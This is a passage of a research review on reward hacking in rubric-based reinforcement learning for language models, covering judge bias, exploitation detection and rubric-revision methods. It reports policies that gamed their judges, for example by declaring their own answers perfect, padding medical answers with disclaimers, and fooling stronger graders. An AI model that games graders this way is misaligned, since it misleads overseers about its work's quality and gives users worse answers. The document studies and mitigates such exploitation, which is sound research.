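Judges that reason before giving a verdict can make exploitation harder to detect. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to measure true quality, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, a result that on its own would look like success.

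### Answers that certify themselves

Early in the instruction-following experiments by He and colleagues, the policy began adding statements that its response was perfect or met every requirement, although no one had deliberately introduced this behavior. The judge gave these responses undeserved rewards.

In response, they first trained the judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. They then added two criteria to every rubric. One checked the response for oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other checked that it was complete, with no final sentence cut off.

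He and colleagues report that the added criteria fully solved the problem, and that without them the policy went back to self-praise and overlong responses. They give examples but no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. The new criteria were also unusually powerful because the reward was all-or-nothing, and a self-praising response that failed one of them earned nothing. In a weighted sum, the same response would lose only a few points and might still gain more by misleading the judge about the other criteria.

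The added criterion relies on the same judge that the self-praise had misled, but gives it an easier task. The judge has to check every instruction to avoid being misled by a claim that all of them were followed, but it only has to detect the claim to penalise it.

### Adding a known bias to a judge

With natural judges, researchers can rarely tell when exploitation begins, because they have no separate measure of quality and several biases operate at once. Wang and colleagues built a test environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), that adds one known bias to an otherwise ordinary judge:

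$$r_{\text{biased}}=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

One judge grades the response against its rubric to give the clean score. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. Training uses the biased score, but the researchers also record the clean score. An ibuprofen answer with a clean score of 0.3 would get 0.8 if it contained self-praise, and would beat a better answer that scored 0.6 without self-praise.

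The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and on health questions, and used a 27-billion-parameter model for both judging roles. The four rewarded features were particular words, a warm or reassuring tone, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers considered exploitation to have started once the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common starting step.

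| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Warm tone | | None |
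| Health | Fixed format | | None |

In the six exploited runs, the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The damage depended on which feature was rewarded. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any added bias scored 47.4. A model rewarded for using particular words scored 44.4, and one rewarded for praising itself scored 36.1, worse than before training. Some of this damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a model as judge. After instruction-following training, the self-praising model scored 10.5 on it, higher than the 8.5 scored by the model trained without bias.

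### How soon exploitation starts and how fast it grows

Wang and colleagues use the term *discoverability* for how easily a policy finds a bias, and they measure it by the starting step. They explain differences in discoverability with the odds ratio in the table, which compares the odds of finding the feature in successful responses with the odds in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature and success tend to occur together, so training for quality also spreads the feature. When the ratio is below 1, responses with the feature tend to have lower clean scores, which cancels part of the bonus. The conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues calculated for trigger words measures much the same relationship.

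Exploitation did start later for features with lower odds ratios within each task, and this order also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. But there were only six runs, and no feature was strongly linked to success, since the highest ratio was only 1.09. Both of the very late starts involved self-praise, so anything else unusual about self-praise, with rarity an obvious candidate, would explain the results equally well. Because every feature earned the same bonus, the timing should depend largely on how often the policy initially produced each one and was rewarded for it, which the odds ratio doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues suggest rarity as the reason for the two runs without exploitation, and think that longer training might have changed the outcome.

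*Exploitability* is how fast the policy amplifies a bias after finding it. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start. The exception was the fixed format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the right words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The format plausibly spread slowly because it was harder to produce, but this explanation is based on only one slow run.

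### Finding the start in the training log

A developer using a real judge has no clean score to watch, so Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for exploitation in an ordinary training log, which contains the prompts, responses, rubrics and visible scores. The agent compares early and late responses and forms a hypothesis about which feature changed. It then measures how common that feature was at steps in between and narrows the search to the steps where it began to spread.

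The table compares it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that separately reads samples from each of 16 fixed steps. The error is the total distance from the true starting step across the six exploited runs.

| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code, with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 | $0.06 |
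| Claude Code, with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Fixed-step monitor | 217 in three runs | 3 | $0.003 |

The first two rows use the same language model, so the search procedure probably accounts for the difference between them. The agent's average error was 20 steps, but 82 of the 120 total steps of error came from the slow-growing format run, where the starting point depends heavily on the chosen threshold. In the other five runs, the agent was never off by more than 16 steps.

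The agent was less reliable at naming the cause. In the run that rewarded a warm tone, it reported padding with commentary, and a second version of the agent, using Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, described one case of self-praise as a format template. A developer who changed the judge based on those labels might fix the wrong fault. The agent also read each log after training had finished, so the experiment doesn't show how soon it would detect exploitation during a run. Because all six test runs contained exploitation, its rate of false alarms on healthy runs is unknown.

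## Does a higher rubric score mean a better answer?

A rubric score can rise for two reasons even when the answers don't improve. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. A better judge solves only the first problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by having stronger models regrade the same answers with and without the rubric.

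They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers but had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

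Even the weak judge was much better than chance. It wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and wrongly refused it in 6.8%. If the answers met about 30% of the criteria, roughly the panel's estimate for the untrained model, the judge accepted 77% of the criteria that were met and 15% of those that were not. The difference between these rates, Youden's J, is about 0.6, so random errors at this level would only have slowed learning.

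### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

Every 25 training steps, each policy answered the same 300 test prompts. The researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge accepted at this checkpoint but had not accepted at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits that all three panel models reject, weighted by points:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k n_k u_k}{\sum_k w_k n_k}$$

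Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $n_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $u_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If an answer about ibuprofen newly earns 5 points for the kidney warning and 3 for the blood pressure warning, and the whole panel rejects only the second credit, the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
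| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine with the weak judge, so a larger policy didn't help.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. Answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, so some criteria gain credit by chance or through a grading error. As real improvement slows, these accidental credits make up a larger share of new credits. The reward curves are clearer evidence of exploitation. When the policy was trained on medicine with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept climbing.

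HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. Mahmoud and colleagues say that it lost 25% of its gain, but by these scores it lost about a fifth. With the strong judge, the score levelled off near 32%. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy at first, then began to undo the improvement, much as happens when a policy overoptimises a reward model.

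### Three kinds of wrong credit

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described why the judge had erred in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The table gives an invented example about ibuprofen for each type.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of a compound criterion met | 36.0% | Names the kidney risk and says which patients face it most | "Ibuprofen can harm your kidneys." |
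| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | States that ibuprofen may raise blood pressure | "Check your blood pressure more often while taking ibuprofen." |
| Loose match of topic or concept | 29.4% | Warns that the combination can damage the kidneys | "Your kidneys clear both drugs from your body." |

The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made nearly the same mix of errors, and that mix barely changed during training. A developer can therefore look for these errors in a small sample of verdicts before training starts.

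Compound criteria, which join requirements with "and" or "or", are the easiest to rewrite. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split them into separate, equally weighted parts in HealthBench Professional, a newer medical benchmark, and regraded the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations changed by up to 15.9 points, in opposite directions for "and" and "or" criteria. When an "and" criterion is split in two, an answer that meets only one part gets half the points, so the judge no longer has to choose between full credit and none. But splitting also lowers the standard if the two parts are useful only together.

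### Better with the rubric, worse without it

The second problem appeared in the medical run with the strong judge. When the panel of three models graded with the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of 500 prompts. When the same panel compared the answers without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. It also rated several qualities of the answers from 1 to 7.

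| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The training judge's mistakes can't explain this reversal, because the panel also found that the trained model met more of the rubric. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and completeness was the only quality that improved.

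The size of the reversal depended on the setting. Overall quality fell in all four runs, but the drop was much smaller in the science run with the strong judge, where the trained model still won 37.6% of comparisons. The drop was also smaller when the medical model answered HealthBench questions, from 4.64 to 4.41, and graders without the rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the HealthBench questions that had a clear winner under both methods.

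### What a list of contents leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria into *presence criteria*, which reward an answer for containing something, and *absence criteria*, which reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. On HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

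The four-part ibuprofen rubric is just as lopsided. It gives nine of its ten points for including certain warnings and advice, and one for staying under 150 words. An answer could earn all nine and also recommend a dangerous dose without losing a point. A rubric's writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every false or needless statement a bad one might contain.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add a disclaimer, such as a line about consulting a doctor, to almost any medical answer.

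The evidence that this imbalance caused the loss of quality is only correlational. When answers to the same prompt met more presence criteria, they also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But any two things that rise during training will be correlated. The share of claims that were false was not correlated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01), so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because its answers contained more claims.

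Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether rubrics miss serious errors. They inserted one medical error, such as a wrong dose, into an otherwise unchanged answer and graded both versions. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on all three medical benchmarks, the most common outcome was both versions getting the same score. On HealthBench, the rubric ranked the pairs correctly only 60% of the time, counting ties as half correct. The clinicians agreed that dosage errors mattered, but these were among the hardest to catch because rubric writers can't predict which wrong number will appear. The experiment didn't involve training, but it shows that a policy could make such errors without losing reward.

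### Changing the reward to test the cause

If too little weight on absence criteria caused the reversal, adding weight should fix it. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same starting model, medical data and instructions for the rubric-free grader. After ordinary rubric training, the model won only 3.1% of comparisons with the starting model. Giving absence criteria more weight raised this to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria instead, that every part of the answer should be necessary and every claim correct, raised it to 4.3%. The effect may have been weak because a long answer almost always contains something unnecessary, and a criterion that every response in a group fails has no effect on the advantages.

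Their own method, FORK, grades an answer sentence by sentence. Precision, $P$, is the share of sentences that are both factually correct and needed to meet the rubric. Recall, $R$, is the usual weighted share of criteria met. In its simplest form, the reward is their harmonic mean:

$$r=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer that earns 90% of the rubric's points but has useful content in only 20% of its sentences gets a reward of 0.33, while one that scores 60% on both measures gets 0.60. The model trained with this reward won 68.0% of comparisons with the original model. Its answers averaged about 3,500 characters and met 32.5% of the rubric by weight, compared with 9,200 characters and 35.7% after ordinary rubric training.

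Compared with the correlations, this is stronger evidence that needless and false content led the graders to prefer the original model. Part of the gain comes from rewarding the same qualities that the graders' instructions emphasised, but the trained model won even more often, 84.8% of the time, when the graders received different instructions.

Cutting length alone doesn't have the same effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which attributes the loss of quality to the weighted sum, also trained a policy under a tighter length limit. Its answers were 42% shorter, but the limit raised their appropriateness score only from 26.0 to 27.1. Adding a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking raised the score to 34.2. This general criterion may have worked better than the ones Ryu and colleagues added because it carried a large weight,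 between a fifth and a half of the original rubric's total.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no grader. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric $C$ in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each prompt. They then calculated how probable the same policy found those answers with and without the rubric. The *self-internalisation gap* is the difference in average log-probability per token:

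$$\Delta=\overline{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}-\overline{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,C)},\qquad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,C)$$

The bars are averages over tokens, answers and prompts. The gap is normally negative because the answers come from the policy that is given the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric.

Those answers are a good target by the rubric's standard. Even before training, the model earned 75% of the panel's medical reward when it could see the rubric, compared with 25% when it couldn't. After training with the weak judge, it never earned more than 38% without seeing the rubric. Much of what rubric training teaches may therefore be how to guess what a hidden rubric contains.

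In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing midway through training, but nothing in the judges' own scores showed that it was time to stop. Across three sizes of policy in medicine, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward out of 100, while stopping at the training judge's highest score lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The gap therefore works as a stopping signal, but using it improves the result only slightly in this setting.

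The gap also can't show what a rubric leaves out, because it measures only how close the policy is to writing rubric-guided answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, but graders without the rubric preferred the original model.

### How reliable are the graders?

The results depend on model graders, and the panel isn't clearly more accurate than the strong judge it checks. Measured against medical experts' verdicts on a separate set of answers, the panel's members had macro F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9, compared with 80.2 for the strong judge and 76.3 for the weak judge. When the panel rejects credit that the strong judge gave, an expert might agree with the judge.

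Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates conservative because they count a credit as wrong only when all three panel models reject it. But physicians may be more generous than models and might accept some of those credits. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, physicians using the same rubrics scored the same answers about 7 points higher than model graders did.

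The comparisons without a rubric may also favour short answers. Graders are instructed to base the factual score on the number of false claims, giving 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. An answer with one false claim out of 10 would score 5, while an answer with three out of 30 would score 3, despite having the same error rate. Graders are also instructed to rank a short, fully accurate answer above a long list with several errors. Counting errors makes sense when each one could harm a patient, but the lower score doesn't show that the trained model's individual claims became less reliable.

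Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so chance could have affected any run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison with a different policy, three runs per subject and two other graders. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each grader, without a rubric, preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
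| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

The reversal in medicine therefore isn't due to chance in a single run, although all three medical studies took their rubrics from RubricHub. In science, the result depends almost entirely on the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's more complete answers even though, when asked separately, it found needless or repeated material in nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-luna gave more weight to that fault. On writing tasks, both graders preferred the trained model.

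### What human experts preferred

Physicians did not compare the trained and original models' answers in any of the three medical training studies. The closest human test was on research plans, and it favored the trained model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write plans. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared its plans with the original model's for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of comparisons. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for 2.

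The experts noticed some of the same faults that the model graders found in medicine. They favoured the trained model in 77.1% of comparisons for meeting the stated requirements and 72.5% for sound experiments, but in only 43.7% for clarity and 36.4% for feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary steps. They evidently thought the extra thoroughness was worth the added complexity in a research plan, but a patient with a question about ibuprofen might prefer a simpler answer.

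Goel and colleagues had also taken precautions. They deducted a full point, as much as a perfect rubric score could earn, from any plan of more than 750 words. They used the model from step 100 because the training judge's gains no longer appeared in scores from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4, after about step 120. There is no comparison model trained without these limits, so how much they helped is unknown. But long answers aren't inevitable, since the instruction-following model in *Autorubric* scored higher on its rubric while writing a third less.

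The experts also graded the plans against the rubric items, which may have influenced their overall preferences. They judged the plans without running the experiments, so the study can't show whether the plans they preferred would have produced better results.

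## Does changing the rubric during training reduce exploitation?

The argument for changing the rubric is that, if it stays fixed, any shortcut that satisfies a criterion keeps earning the reward. Criteria that every response meets also stop distinguishing between responses, and the policy develops faults that nobody foresaw when writing the rubric. The developer should therefore change the rubric as the policy changes.

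### How well the premises hold

When a model trains for a long time on fixed criteria, its training score can keep rising after the quality of its answers starts to fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the policy's answers to HealthBench's hard prompts. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. Motwani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained story-writing models on one criterion at a time. Performance on that criterion improved throughout the 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked around step 100.

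Neither experiment shows that the fixed criteria caused the exploitation, because the judge was fixed too. By step 600 of the medical run, the training judge marked 87.7% of the criteria as met, while the stronger judge marked only 48.7%. Much of the problem was that the training judge gave credit for criteria the answers didn't meet, and a new rubric graded by the same judge may not solve that.

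A criterion that every response in a group meets adds nothing to the training signal, because subtracting the group's mean removes any points that all the responses earn. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, found that as training went on, more and more of their original criteria had been met by every response in a group at least once. But a criterion that all eight responses in one group meet may still separate the next eight. If each response independently has a 95% chance of meeting it, all eight will do so only 66% of the time. When Tian and colleagues tested retired criteria on new responses, all eight earned full credit in only 56% of groups at the end of the first pass through the data. In the other 44%, the retired criteria would have been useful again.

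Identical rewards can also mean that the responses have become alike. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) alternated on a fixed schedule between training a policy and training the same model to write rubrics. The share of groups of responses with identical rewards stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000, so scheduled changes didn't keep the rewards informative. Their own method revises the rubric only for groups whose responses still vary in wording or meaning.

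The criteria that best distinguish responses are not always the best ones to train on. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ most. Late in training, it scored 27.0% with the stronger judge, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary rubric. The gap could be due to chance, but it could also plausibly arise because responses may differ most on the criteria that the policy is just learning to exploit.

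The premise about new faults is well supported. Self-praise appeared unplanned in earlier experiments. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a research agent that copies retrieved text word for word to improve its citation score.

### Grading on a random subset

Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues, removes a random share of the criteria at each training step but always keeps at least three. The judge's verdicts on the remaining criteria determine the reward. The judge must score every response in a group on the same subset, because comparing the scores of two ibuprofen answers would be meaningless if one were scored on the kidney warning and the other on length.

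Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_{k,i}$ the difference between response $i$'s verdict on it and the group's average verdict. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the response's lead over its group, before any normalisation, has the following mean and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_{k,i},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_{k,i}^2$$

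Dropout only rescales the average lead a response has under the full rubric, so it doesn't really change what training rewards on average. It adds noise, especially to leads that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two responses are each 6 points ahead of their groups, one because of a single criterion and the other because of six criteria that contribute a point each. With $f=0.5$, both leads average 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and 1.2 for the second.

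Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts, though they offer this only as an intuition. However, a shortcut such as opening with a tidy summary can satisfy similar criteria on thousands of prompts, and the noise partly averages out across them.

The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy. A separate policy, trained on science rubrics, was tested on ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

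| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, hard prompts | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench, hard prompts | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Ending the run early would have helped more. On ResearchQA, the best score without dropout was 10 points higher than the late average with it. However, finding when the score is best requires the stronger judge, which costs at least 20 times as much per token.

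The medical gain may be due to chance. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, two runs with 50% dropout averaged 26.2% and 23.1% on HealthBench, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The science result is more convincing, because all six dropout runs, covering three model sizes and two dropout rates, beat their baselines by 2.1 to 7.0 points. The science gain therefore held up under a judge that wasn't used in training, but no people graded the answers. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

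Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria. If ordinary dropout removes each criterion independently half the time, both near-duplicates disappear only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the policy can still earn the reward through whichever remains. Block Dropout removes near-duplicates together. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the largest gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical setting, where it compares one of two runs of each method. Comparing the other run of each would give a loss of 1.1 points.

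Motwani and colleagues also tried random dropping on stories, using absolute scores. It raised the win rate against the untrained model from 57.5% to 65.7% on FictionBench but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on Creative Writing v3.

### Adding one criterion at a time

Rubric Curriculum RL, the method of Motwani and colleagues, starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. Each response gets a win rate within its group on every active criterion, and its reward is the weighted average of those win rates.

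From step 200 to step 299, the story rubric has three active criteria. Suppose two stories in a group of eight beat the following numbers of the seven others:

| Story | Follows the prompt (0.25) | Coherent plot (0.25) | Character depth (0.5, newest) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 0.64 |
| B | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0.57 |

With equal weights, story B would score higher than story A, 0.67 to 0.57. The curriculum scores A higher because the policy is meant to be learning about characters at this stage. At step 300, a fourth criterion gets half the weight and the first three drop to one-sixth each.

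Once all 13 criteria are active, the last still has half the weight and each of the others has about 4%. In the HealthBench version, the last criterion is clarity, so factual correctness and avoiding harmful advice have about 4% each. A medical developer might prefer to require those two throughout training.

The judge was again a frozen copy of the policy, Qwen3-4B. The baseline used absolute scores and the full rubric from the start. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compared the stories, the baseline's win rate against the untrained model levelled off early at 55% to 65%, while the curriculum policy's reached about 75% by step 1,300. Three professional annotators also preferred the curriculum policy's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.55). They didn't compare the curriculum policy with the baseline, so their preferences don't show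 whether changing the rubric helped.

The full method also replaces absolute scores with win rates, which account for most of the gain in the FictionBench results given earlier. Adding the curriculum to win rates gained only 4.3 points, and adding it to absolute scores made the result slightly worse. The curriculum's effect also depends on the order of the criteria. On Creative Writing v3, three random orders gave win rates of 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%, compared with 68.2% for a fixed rubric with win rates. On FictionBench, all three random orders did at least as well as the planned one. It is unclear how much the curriculum itself improves stories.

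The evidence that the full method reduces degenerate text is stronger. On an automatic measure of repeated phrases, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 11.5, the fixed-rubric policy 13.6 and the curriculum policy 7.5. At least one of the fixed-rubric policy's stories also contained a string of stray symbols mid-sentence. This comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of win rates.

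On HealthBench, changing the criteria mattered more. The table shows improvements over the untrained model on the full benchmark and on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals validated.

| Training reward | Full benchmark | Validated subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed general criteria, absolute scores | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Fixed criteria written for each prompt | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| Curriculum, absolute scores | +13.4% | +23.9% |
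| Curriculum, win rates | +14.6% | +25.4% |

With absolute scores, the curriculum added 5.1 points on the full benchmark and 16.3 on the subset; using win rates added only another 1.2 and 1.5 points. On the full benchmark, fixed criteria written for each prompt matched the curriculum with absolute scores. The curriculum's advantage may also come partly from judging each criterion separately, since the fixed-rubric judge gave one score for the whole list. Motwani and colleagues argue that an overall verdict carries much less information about any single criterion.

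### Replacing criteria that every response meets

Tian and colleagues' method, RARE, changes a criterion only when all eight responses in a group earn full credit for it. GPT-5.4 then compares the responses and writes up to three replacements. The judge rescores the same responses before the policy update. All other criteria and their scores stay the same.

In one example, all eight video scripts included every element the prompt required, so the criterion for required elements no longer distinguished between them. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its events. One script kept full credit because its ending accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because it presented the ghost as a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

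Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 5,400 requests for video scripts, with Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge. GPT-5.4 scored the results on 12 fixed measures. Each figure below is an average of four runs.

| Rubric | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fixed, written for each prompt | 72.0 |
| Fixed, shared by all prompts of a type | 72.8 |
| Replacements that describe desired qualities | 74.0 |
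| Replacements that describe observed flaws | 75.8 |
| Mixture of the two | 74.6 |
| Shared rubric, revised periodically | 73.9 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to scripts | 70.4 |

The best version scored 3.8 points above the fixed rubric it started from, but only 3.0 above the better of the two fixed rubrics. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and scored the test, so its preferences could have raised the result. However, Claude Sonnet 5, which was not used in training, also preferred the RARE policy's scripts to the fixed-rubric policy's for all three types of video.

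Human raters also confirmed this gain. Five computer science PhD students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each script, and each pair received three ratings. The majority preferred the RARE script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13, and the other nine had no winner. Counting those nine as half a win for each method gives RARE a win rate of 70.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60.0% to 80.8%. This is more direct evidence for changing the rubric than the curriculum's human test, because it compared RARE with a fixed rubric. However, it comes from one training run per type of video, and the raters were not scriptwriters.

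In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of revising the rubric, Tian and colleagues continued training from the same checkpoint with either the original shared rubric or a revised one, keeping the data in the same order. After 20 steps, the model trained with the revised rubric scored 0.8 points higher on GPT-5.4's measures.

The replacements separated the scripts again in 78.2% of cases. Of the successful replacements that reappeared unchanged in the second pass through the data, 24.5% no longer separated the scripts. The procedure needed only 7.8% more calls to the judge and the criterion writer. Gains on other writing were smaller. On WritingBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the RARE policy 8.34 out of 10 and the fixed-rubric policy 8.26, in a single run of each.

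### Writing criteria from current responses

A developer can add new criteria at every training step instead of waiting for an existing one to stop working. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues did this in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). They paired responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version. For each prompt, o3-mini examined eight pairs, described differences that the rubric didn't cover, and turned them into about eight weighted criteria. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded responses on both these and the original human-written criteria. For example, if the current policy's ibuprofen answers began to include self-praise, o3-mini could add a criterion against it.

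The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained separately on general requests and on expert science and mathematics questions. The table compares the human-written rubrics alone with two ways of adding to them. In the middle column, o3-mini wrote the added criteria using single responses from the policy before training, so they couldn't reflect later changes in the policy. The last column uses the policy from the previous step for comparison.

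| Test | Human-written rubric | Plus criteria from the untrained model's responses | Plus criteria from current comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, rubric score | 61.0 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Expert questions, rubric score | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |

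Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in training, produced the rubric scores in the first two rows using only human-written criteria. These scores confirm that the extra criteria helped, but most of the improvement came without adapting the criteria as the policy changed. A longer fixed rubric might therefore have done nearly as well on these two tests. On AlpacaEval, current comparisons beat the human-written rubric by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after correcting for length.

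DR Tulu applies the same idea to research agents that search the web. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses retrieved documents to write criteria for each question that stay in place throughout training. At each training step, it reads the current responses and adds criteria for new strengths and faults, such as copying sources word for word. The program then discards any added criterion on which all responses score the same. Of the rest, it keeps a limited number with the widest spread of scores.

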